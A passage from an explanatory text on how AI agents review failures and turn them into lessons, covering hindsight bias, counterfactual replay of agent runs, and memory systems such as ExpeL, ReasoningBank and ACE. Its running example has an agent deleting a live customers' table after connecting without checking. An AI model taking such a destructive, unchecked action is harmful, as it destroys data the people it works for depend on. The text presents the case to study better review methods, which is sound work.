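The lesson had this effect only when it followed a reported failure. When models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. Nakayashiki did not test a note that only repeated the news of the failure, so part of the effect could come from mentioning the failure twice rather than from the advice.

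Lucky successes did much less harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failures is worded as though something needs fixing. The log also contained evidence against the worse tool, and an agent without such a log might be more easily misled by a lucky success.

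### How the advice went wrong

The models behind this average differed widely. After a chance failure, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool when the lesson was in memory. Qwen 3.8 Max chose it in 39.1% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%. Each model read lessons it had written itself, so a model with a high rate may have written worse lessons or applied them badly.

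Some of the printed examples suggest both happened. In one world, the better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196. After the better one failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the alternative tool within the same run. That is reasonable advice after a failed first attempt, but the new session applied it to the first choice of the next run and started with the worse tool.

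Grok 4.7 drew a more questionable conclusion in another world, writing that historical success rates were only a weak way to choose between tools. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote of a similar case that one failure "is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the tool with the better record.

Searching lessons for the name of the worse tool would not have identified the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of its lessons after a chance failure and was never misled, while Grok 4.7 named it in none of its lessons but switched to it in 10.5% of runs. A model that resisted bad orders could still be misled by its own lessons. Kimi K3 never obeyed an unexplained order in its memory to use the worse tool in 1,024 answers, but it switched to that tool after 12.5% of chance failures when the memory held its own lessons.

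### When a recent failure is evidence

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events and that the next run had always started normally. The interaction was 4.2 points in these worlds and 18.1 points in the others. The two halves contained different worlds, so this is not a strict test of the statement's effect, but most of the interaction came from worlds where the log left it unclear whether failures were independent.

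Switching tools after a failure is clearly an error if failures are independent, but if they aren't, a recent failure may mean that something has broken. The calculation for tool A assumed that its reliability never changes. On that assumption, A would have to fail 121 times in a row before its estimated reliability fell below B's, though a sensible engineer would suspect a fault long before that.

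Suppose instead that there was a 1% chance before the run that A had broken and would keep failing until someone repaired it. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(broken | failure) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.103) ≈ 0.09

The agent should now expect A to succeed about 82% of the time, compared with 60% for B. A second failure in a row would raise the chance of a fault to about 49% and lower A's expected success rate to about 46%, so the agent should then switch to B. If the initial chance of a fault had been more than about 5%, the agent should have switched after the first failure.

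This could justify some switching in the worlds where the log did not mention independence. It does not explain why models switched so much more often with the lesson, since every observation in the lesson was also in the log or the report of the previous run. However, the prompt described memory items only as saved from earlier runs, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the lesson drew on wider experience.

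### Two remedies and the no-change option

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a three-sentence note saying that the model should judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, that one outcome does not show whether a decision was right, and that the model could recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. Adding the note lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

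The second version used the same neutral instruction for successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. Because two things changed at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the no-change option.

| Model | Irrelevant fact | Original instruction | Note on decision quality | Neutral instruction with no-change option |
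|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
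| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |

Neither remedy worked for every model. The note worked better than the neutral instruction for Grok 4.7, but the neutral instruction worked far better for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. These comparisons between models are exploratory, and each model gave only one answer per world in each condition.

Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so the remedies are untested in cases where the agent should change its behavior. A model that readily answers "nothing needs to change" might overlook a tool that has broken. One safeguard is to record the failure even when the review recommends no change. Tool A's record would become 216 successes in 241 runs, and the next reviewer could see any series of failures.

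In the experiment, each model also read only one lesson, once, and named a tool without running it. A working agent may retrieve several lessons that reinforce or contradict each other, and it may lack a reliable log to check them against. The 11.6% figure therefore does not estimate how often real agents abandon good tools after a failure.

### Hindsight in other tests of language models

Researchers have tested language models for hindsight bias for several years. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including this one. Almeida and colleagues found in 2024, according to Nakayashiki, that knowing the outcome affected models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than people's.

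Newer models did not show hindsight bias in an experiment reported in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). The models first estimated the probabilities of various outcomes in 90 everyday situations. They then learned that one outcome had happened and estimated its probability again, after being told to ignore that knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities the second time, whereas people typically give higher ones.

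Overcorrection could explain the low estimates. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher without the instruction to ignore the outcome, although Jhang does not identify a cause. The situations also came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training. They included no decision for the model to evaluate, so the result provides little evidence about outcome bias.

Even an unbiased reviewer knows more than the agent did when it acted. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, a 2026 study of medical diagnosis, ten models chose which evidence to gather about a patient. With three items of evidence, they reached the correct diagnosis in 33.1% of cases when they chose without knowing what each item would show. When they could see the whole case except the diagnosis before choosing, accuracy was 73.5%. A reviewer with the full record could easily conclude that an agent had overlooked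 an obvious test, even though the same model would often have overlooked it too without that record.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) found a related problem in clinical AI systems. When the systems received a patient's complete record, 28% of the faults in their decisions were claims that the evidence available at the time did not support. The share was 15% when they received the evidence step by step. The researchers gave each piece of evidence a random four-character code, so if a system cited a code from later in the record, they could tell it was using hindsight. Developers could label the steps of an agent's trajectory in the same way.

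### Reviewing without the outcome

Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome they already knew, but a developer can give a fresh copy of a model a record that leaves the outcome out. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach with race and gender, using GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. When GPT-4.1 was asked to answer as if it didn't know a person's race and gender, its answers moved further from those it gave when it really didn't know, with the average difference rising from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. When the models could see the answer of a copy that had never received this information, they mostly adopted it, and their decisions came closer to the blind ones than with any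 other method.

The study did not test knowledge of outcomes, and both models are now old, but a review could use the same method. In the database case, a fresh copy of the agent would receive the record up to step 4, list the possible next actions, and estimate each one's risks before learning what had happened to the table.

The request must not reveal the answer. A copy asked "Was it a mistake not to check the connection?" would know where to look. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own requests to a copy, it never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the requests, depending on the instruction.

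A blind copy might also skip the check. This would show that the model tends to make that choice, but not that the choice was sound. The reviewer would still have to weigh the minute a check takes against the risk of deleting the live table.

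## Testing the alternative by replaying the task

A reviewer who weighs the effort of a check against the risk still assumes that the check would have saved the table. People can't go back and test that kind of assumption about their own mistakes, but developers can sometimes test it for an agent, because much of an agent's work happens inside software that they can restore to an earlier state. They can then have the agent take the other action and see what happens.

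### Counterfactuals as causal claims

"If I had checked, the table would have survived" is a claim about cause and effect in one case. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described three steps for evaluating such claims. The steps require a causal model, which is a list of the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. In the database case, the table's survival depends on which database is active, whether the agent checks, whether the check returns the right answer, and whether the agent acts on it.

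1. **Infer the hidden circumstances.** The customers' table is gone, so the live database must have been active. The agent should have put the chance of this at 5% beforehand, but the reviewer can now treat it as certain.
2. **Change the action.** The reviewer replaces the unchecked connection at step 5 with a check, and leaves everything before it as it was, including the active database.
3. **Predict the result.** Suppose the check returns the right answer 99% of the time and the agent acts on it 95% of the time. The table would then have survived with a probability of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94.

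A reviewer who skipped the first step would instead be estimating how often a check would save a live table across all jobs of this kind. That figure is only about 0.05 × 0.94 ≈ 5%, because the test database is active in 95% of those jobs.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model go through these steps by reasoning about the record of a failure. A replay needs less reasoning because the restored state already contains the hidden circumstances that the model would otherwise have to infer, and running the agent replaces predicting what it would do.

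### The value of an alternative action

A language model can act differently each time, even from the same state, so a single replay settles little. Let *s* be the state just before the decision, *a* the action the agent took and *a*′ the alternative. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected result if the run resumes from *s* with action *a* and the same agent then continues. The value of the alternative is

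*Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose a developer restores the state before step 5 forty times, in an isolated copy of both databases. A replay counts as a success if the agent changes the test table and leaves the live one intact. In 20 replays the agent checks first, and it succeeds in 14. In the other 20 it connects without checking and succeeds in 5, because it sometimes notices the live database before running the command. The estimated value of checking is 14/20 − 5/20 = 0.45, with a standard error of

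√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.14

The 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. Checking almost certainly helped, but by how much is uncertain. Halving the standard error would take four times as many replays.

Without replays of the original action, the developer would compare the check's 70% success rate with one known failure and give the check far too much credit, since an agent that simply tried again would succeed 25% of the time without having learned anything. One replay of each action is also too few, because the check would succeed and the original action fail only 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 53% of the time.

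*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) similarly defines a step's effect as the difference in utility between the real run and one where that step is deleted, replaced or neutralized. Deleting a step wouldn't help with the database, where the mistake was a missing check. Someone has to propose the missing action before a replay can test it.

### Whether to replay the bad luck

A replay can repeat the chance events of the original run or draw new ones, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier case, the more reliable tool A happened to fail and tool B would have worked. If every replay includes the same temporary fault, A always fails and B always succeeds, but if each replay draws new faults, A succeeds more often than B.

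A developer judging whether a decision was good should therefore vary everything the agent couldn't have known. In the database case, that means making the test database active in about 95% of the replays. The forty replays above all had the live database active, so they measure what the check would have done in this accident.

Reproducing a task's random events exactly in a replay is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. Five copies restored from each saved state all behaved alike, which made the method look reliable. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

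The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched the original. The final scores had matched even before this fix, so a developer who compared only scores would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first resuming from a restored state without changing anything and reporting how closely it follows the original run.

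### Debugging by intervention

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) uses replays to search for the step that caused a failure. The method goes back to each step in turn, has the agent choose again, and lets it continue many times. Because the agent also chooses again at every later step, an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. For example, going back to step 2, where the agent listed the project's files, would give it another chance to check the connection at step 5. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still improves the result.

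This rule can select a different step from the usual definition of the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. If the agent sometimes stopped for confirmation at step 7, Shah's rule would select step 7, even though a check at step 5 would also have saved the table.

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together, such as a missing check and a missing confirmation. For these, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages how much a step adds to the chance of failure across different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial test where two steps had to go wrong together, the method gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and a harmless third step about 0. The scores should have added up to 0.91. Shah checked the method only on artificial cases.

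In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations for real failures by a team of GPT-4o agents that researched questions on the web. One agent planned the work and instructed the others. The team often made a new plan partway through a task, so a language model divided the record of each failed task into separate tries and proposed a mistake in each. It then rewrote the plan or instruction at the point of the proposed mistake, and the team reran the task from there three times.

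An explanation counted as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded. It counted as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction in at least two runs but made little or no progress, and as partly confirmed if they made some progress without succeeding. Everything else was inconclusive, usually because the agents had not followed the new instruction.

| Tasks | Tries tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
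|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

One refuted explanation concerned a question about train passengers. The reviewing model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, so it instructed the agent to open that file. The agent had already opened it, and the task failed again. In an inconclusive case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added one and improved PDF handling, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable.

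The refutations may be the most useful result, because a reviewer can't get them just by reading the record. The confirmations are weaker evidence because the main comparison includes no runs that resumed from the same point without an edit, so some successes may be luck. If unedited reruns each had a 25% chance of succeeding, they would pass the two-out-of-three test 16% of the time. With a 10% chance, they would pass 3% of the time. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited step was the only cause.

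They compared their method with two kinds of self-critique at the end of the run. In one, a model criticized the final answer and rewrote it. In the other, the team of agents received the criticism and worked for one more round. Neither fixed any of 26 failed cases, while 17.6% of the edited runs succeeded. The comparison favors the edited runs because they had about four starting points per case and three runs from each. Still, the result makes sense, because by the end of a long attempt the agents may have gone too far wrong for criticism of the answer to help.

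*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis. Its method located errors more accurately than other methods using the same reviewing model on all four test sets. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the study included replays with an uninformative message and replays with the correction at the wrong step. These controls help separate the value of the diagnosis from the effect of interrupting the agent and letting it try again.

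Replays can also test how an agent responds to its own record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Rates of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A self-review might therefore catch more errors if it presented the agent's conclusions as someone else's.

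### Imagined repairs and executed ones

Many reviews only imagine the alternative. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, traces the problem back through the record, and has a model propose up to four repairs. The model then rates each repair on how fully it would resolve the complaint and how little it would change. The method can also propose an action the agent should have taken but didn't, so it suits the example of the missing database check.

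SIRCA's accuracy was 37% and 14% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method's on the two parts of Who&When, the set of failures in which people marked the faulty steps. These scores measure agreement with people who had also read the records, so they don't show that the imagined repairs would have worked.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues' *CausalFlow* (2026) tries up to three replacements for a suspect step and checks whether the task would then succeed. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (43%). But the system ran the repaired attempt only for programming problems, where it fixed 201 of 488 failures. For the other 354 repairs, in arithmetic, web search and medical browsing, it predicted the outcome.

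CausalFlow repaired 41% of failures on the programming problems. A simpler method, in which the model criticized and rewrote its own answer, repaired 80% but made larger changes. CausalFlow also identifies a step as a cause of the failure if any one of the three alternatives works. If each had a 25% chance of working for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, at least one would work 58% of the time.

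Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reading a failed run and replaying it. When their reviewing agent could also rerun the system to check its hypotheses, its accuracy at finding the decisive step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it found the step in six more of the 220 failures. The test may understate how much replay helps because, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, each replay covered only three steps after the change, often too few to show whether the task would succeed.

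### Counterfactual Distillation

A replay can also supply training data. Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Distillation*, describe a method with five steps:

1. **Reflect.** Every few rounds, or after a failure, the agent reads its record and writes a lesson *L*.
2. **Pick a step.** In the same answer, it names the step it would redo.
3. **Restore the state.** The system resets the environment and repeats the original actions up to that step.
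4. **Act again.** The agent sees the lesson while it chooses one revised action *a*′, then continues without the lesson.
5. **Train.** The model learns to choose *a*′ from the original record alone.

The agent therefore chooses *a*′ with probability π_θ(*a*′ | *s*, *L*), where *s* is the task and the record up to the chosen step, but training raises π_θ′(*a*′ | *s*), the probability without the lesson. The training process minimizes

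Loss = −E[log π_θ′(*a*′ | *s*)] − β E[log π_θ′(*a* | *s*)]

The first average is over the revised actions. The second, weighted by β, is over actions from a sample of successful attempts, so that the model keeps producing actions that already work.

Ge and colleagues compared Counterfactual Distillation with the untrained models and with GRPO, Early Experience and ACE. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. Early Experience first trains the model to predict how the environment will respond. ACE keeps written advice in the context. Counterfactual Distillation started from models already trained with GRPO. The table gives the share of tasks solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. The programming results are for Qwen2.5-72B and the others are for Qwen2.5-7B, both old models.

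| Task | GRPO, one attempt | With Counterfactual Distillation, one attempt | GRPO, 128 attempts | With Counterfactual Distillation, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 67.5% | 66.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Household chores | 69.5% | 67.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| Science experiments | 27.2% | 27.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Box-pushing puzzles | 58.2% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| Programming | 20.5% | 17.1% | 37.0% | 47.9% |

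The method beat every alternative on all five tasks when given 128 attempts, but with one attempt it did worse than GRPO on three of them. An agent at work often gets only one attempt, so the results for a version that alternated between this method and GRPO may be more relevant. That version solved 78.7% of the puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 70.7% after extra GRPO alone. For online shopping, the figures were 74.3% and 71.2%.

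Removing the lessons from the context during training improved the results. A model trained on the same revised actions with the lessons left in, then tested without them, solved 72.0% of the puzzles in 128 attempts instead of 78.4%. The revised actions helped less on the science tasks. Compared with training only on successful attempts, they increased the number of tasks solved in 128 attempts by three to seven out of 150, depending on the model.

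These gains show that training on the revised actions can help, but they don't show that the agent's diagnoses were right. The published procedure stores a revised action as soon as the agent takes it, before the new branch has succeeded or failed. The version that alternates with GRPO is the only one that checks for success, and it uses the check to select which reflections to train on. The experiments also don't compare the agent's diagnoses with a randomly chosen step or an irrelevant lesson, so some of the benefit could come from trying unusual actions at many different points.

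In one published example, an agent had to boil apple juice in a simulated laboratory and failed after trying several times to walk to a counter and a stove. The agent's review focused on the step where it had picked up an apple, but the lesson was to plan the whole procedure first and avoid actions that the environment rejects. Success on the next branch would not have shown that picking up the apple was the mistake.

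Some evidence suggests that returning to an earlier step is useful in itself. With the same number of program runs, Qwen2.5-72B solved 54.3% of programming problems when it returned to a chosen step with a lesson, 49.5% when it kept revising its latest program, and 48.7% when it started afresh each time. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of step from that of the lesson's content.

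### Where replay breaks down

Ge and colleagues note that their method needs an environment they can restore, and much real work is done in environments that can't be restored. Replaying an irreversible action can also repeat the damage. If the developer replayed step 7 against the live database, the agent would delete the restored table again. The replay needs an isolated copy, and the company's only backup is six hours old. To avoid causing real damage, Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools and leave out tools with real side effects.

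A replay needs to start from the right state, and editing the record doesn't restore that state. If the developer returned to step 7 and added text showing that the agent had checked the connection, the agent would still be connected to the live database. The replay would then test how the agent acts on a false belief instead of how it acts after a real check.

Replaying a task is harder when it involved other people, because they can't be restored as easily as a database. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then replays the user's later messages as recorded. If the user would have written the same messages anyway, this measures how much the reply mattered. But a user who received a better answer might have asked something else. For example, the record doesn't contain the answer the user would have given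 if the database agent had stopped to ask for confirmation.

Websites may also have changed since the original run, or the provider may have replaced the model. Developers can save old pages and tool results, but an alternative action may request a page that nobody saved. Shah notes that even an unchanged model on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the number of requests processed together affects the arithmetic.

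Simulators can fill some of these gaps, but a replay is only as accurate as the simulator. When a language model plays the user, its replies are guesses about what the user would have said. A copy with only the test database would make the unchecked connection look safe, because it would lack the condition that caused the accident.

### What a review may claim without a replay

A reviewer who can't replay the whole task can often test part of the claim. If nobody has changed the settings, a harmless command can show whether the check would have returned the right answer. The developer can then give that answer to a fresh copy of the agent that has its tools disconnected, and see whether it changes course. These steps test two of the assumptions behind "the table would have survived" without risking any data.

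The wording of the review should match the evidence:

| Evidence | What the review may claim |
|---|---|
| Repeated replays of both actions from a matching state | "The agent succeeded in 14 of 20 replays with the check and 5 of 20 without it." |
| Replays in an approximate copy | The same kind of figures, with a list of known differences between the copy and the original |
| A test of one part | "The check identifies the live database correctly. Whether the agent would have acted on it is untested." |
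| The record only | "The agent connected without checking. A check would probably have revealed the live database, if it had worked and the agent had read the result." |

A reviewer who has only the record can be confident about what the agent did and what it had already read. The claim that another action would have succeeded remains a hypothesis, and the reviewer should label it as one.

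## Turning the review into a lesson for later tasks

A review can run to several pages, and the next agent that works on a database is unlikely to receive all of it. The reviewer has to reduce it to a short text that changes what that agent does. After the loss of the customers' table, the reviewer could write "Be more careful with databases" or "When a settings file names two databases, print the active one before a destructive command."

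The vague version is bad advice, even though it is hard to disagree with. An agent that reads it still has to work out what being careful involves, and might respond by double-checking harmless queries. Nobody could tell from a trajectory whether the agent had followed it. The specific version gives the agent a situation it can recognize and a command it can run.

### What a useful lesson contains

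Even the specific version leaves out why the check matters and when to skip it. A fuller lesson has five parts:

| Part | In the database lesson |
|---|---|
| Situation | A settings file names more than one database, and the next command would delete or overwrite data. |
| Action | Print the name of the active database and compare it with the request. |
| Reason | Both databases can contain a table of the same name, so finding the table doesn't show that the connection is right. |
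| Evidence | The record of the failed attempt, especially steps 3, 5 and 7, and the results of any replays. |
| Limits | One check per connection is enough. Commands that only read data don't need it. |

The reason for a lesson helps an agent apply it to a case that differs in detail, such as two storage accounts with folders of the same name. The evidence lets a later reviewer correct or discard the lesson. The limits keep the agent from turning a sensible check into endless checking.

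In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), a model records each recurring mistake in a template with the failure, its cause and a correction. One record comes from a simulated catapult puzzle, where an agent kept fine-tuning a setting although tiny changes sent the projectile to very different places. The correction says that if two consecutive shots land more than 1.5 units apart after a small change, the agent should stop adjusting in small steps and repeatedly halve the range it is searching. The agent can tell when this lesson applies because it can measure the distance between two shots.

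Lessons of this form resemble implementation intentions, people's if-then plans such as "when I get home on Monday, I'll go for a run." The usual explanation for why they work is that people notice the cue more readily and start the action without deliberating again. A lesson like "be more careful" is closer to thoughts about character traits, which were less effective at prompting intentions in Smallman's experiments.

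Unlike a person, an agent can't rely on the cue to bring the plan to mind. Many systems search their memory only once, at the start of a task, using the task's description. A request to change a table's structure doesn't mention a settings file, and the agent learns that there are two databases only at step 3, so a search at the start could easily miss the lesson. To avoid this, the lesson can also name the kind of task where the situation arises, or the system can search again while the agent works.

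### How three systems write and reuse lessons

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that carries lessons from one task to another. The agent practices on a set of training tasks and uses Reflexion to retry those it fails. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and also looks for patterns shared by successful attempts at different tasks. Comparing attempts at the same task lets the model study an alternative that was actually tried, whereas in most self-reviews the alternative is only imagined.

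The model uses these comparisons to edit a single list of rules. It can add a rule, rewrite one, or vote one up or down. Each rule starts with a score of two, which rises when the model rewrites the rule or votes for it and falls when the model votes against it. The system deletes a rule when its score reaches zero. On a new task, the agent receives the whole list, along with records of its past successes on the most similar tasks.

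*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons as separate items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. After every task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and extracts several items, which the system adds to the collection without removing or revising old ones. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

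On a set of online shopping tasks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it had lessons from its failures as well as its successes. It completed 39.0% of the tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from its successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed ACE, the system described in *Agentic Context Engineering*, to avoid a problem they call context collapse. In one of their tests, a model rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without notes.

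ACE therefore makes small edits to a list of separate entries. One model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns these into new or revised entries. An ordinary program, not a language model, then merges them into the list. Each entry has counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. On a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%.

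In ExpeL, the database lesson would lose its evidence, because the prompt tells the model not to mention the attempts, on the grounds that "all the rules should be GENERALLY APPLICABLE". ReasoningBank would keep the lesson indefinitely, whether or not it was right. ACE would keep a record of how the lesson had performed, but that record would depend on the agent's own opinion of what had helped.

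### Whether lessons help on new tasks

The developers of all three systems reported gains, but a broader comparison in October 2026 was less favorable to stored rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested several kinds of memory in simulations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments, using three open-weight models. Each agent practiced for ten rounds of 50 tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. The table shows the percentage of those unseen tasks it solved.

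| Model and task | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL | Past records | Stored rules | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 96.0 |
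| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, chores | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 52.9 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 59.9 |

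Reflection improved later work here. Reflexion beat the agent without memory in all nine settings, by more than 11 percentage points in six of them. ExpeL was less reliable. It helped in six settings but did worse than no memory in three, and with Llama-4-Scout it cut success on the chores from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Plain records of past attempts beat stored rules in seven of the nine settings. Keeping both averaged 49.3%, barely more than the rules alone. With Llama-4-Scout, the combined memory got worse in later rounds, which resembles the forgetting that BenchTrace reported.

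The best average came from the researchers' own method, Anti-Persistence, which keeps the records and writes temporary guidance from them for each task. For a new task, it chooses one of four options. The agent can read similar records directly, or a model can use them to write a pattern to imitate, a general strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. The agent uses the guidance for that one task, and the system then throws it away. To choose an option, the system looks up similar past tasks and calculates

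Score = average reward + *c*√(log *N* ÷ *n*)

where *N* is the number of similar attempts it found and *n* is the number that used this option. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small charge for writing guidance. The second term, whose size the constant *c* sets, favors options the system has rarely tried.

This choice among options could explain part of the advantage over the other methods, so Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also compared versions that differed only in whether they discarded the guidance or stored it for later tasks. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on the chores was 54.7% with the guidance discarded and 26.7% with it stored. Qwen3-Coder-Next's rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

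These results count against storing guidance by default, but they don't show that every stored lesson does harm. The stored guidance in that comparison had been written for one task, so its poor fit with other tasks is unsurprising. The researchers also tested Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks in simulated apps, using matched sets of correct and incorrect rules written in advance. It solved 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules (five more tasks) and 20% with the incorrect ones (about one fewer).

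Screening new rules had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each rule before the system stored it, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the screened rules to Anti-Persistence, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They did not publish the data needed to judge how much of either change was due to chance.

Lessons can also help on tasks where a model's training is of little use. In the physics puzzles that Chandra and colleagues designed, agents run experiments before committing to an answer. Lessons from easier levels raised success on the catapult level from 11% to 44%. The agents had tested those lessons through repeated experiments, which is rarely possible when reviewing real work.

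### How a wrong rule can reproduce itself

Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of the error. Suppose the database agent had stored the false rule "If the table has the right name, the connection is right" and skipped the check on its next ten jobs. If the test database is active 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that all ten jobs go well. If they did, the memory would contain ten successful records in which the agent found the table by name and went ahead. A model that looks for habits shared by successful attempts could easily write the same rule again, even if someone had deleted the original.

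Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. They express the chance of it happening when a model writes a new rule as a product of three probabilities:

P(a bad rule leads to another stored bad rule) = *q* × α × η

Here *q* is the chance that the model is working from records made while a bad rule was in the agent's context, α is the chance that it then writes a bad rule, and η is the chance that the system stores that rule. If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, their product would be 0.18.

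Each factor has a different remedy. A system can lower *q* by leaving out records made under a rule that someone has since rejected, which requires noting which rules the agent could see during each attempt. Better evidence in the review should lower α, and screening new rules lowers η. Anti-Persistence makes η zero because it stores no rules, but it doesn't make α zero, so bad temporary guidance can still affect a record that a model later learns from.

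The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than the explanation. The researchers flagged a rule as bad if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But a rule that agents retrieve mainly for hard tasks would look bad by this measure even if it was correct, and so would its descendants. The researchers present the result only as an association.

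### The cost of keeping failures in the context

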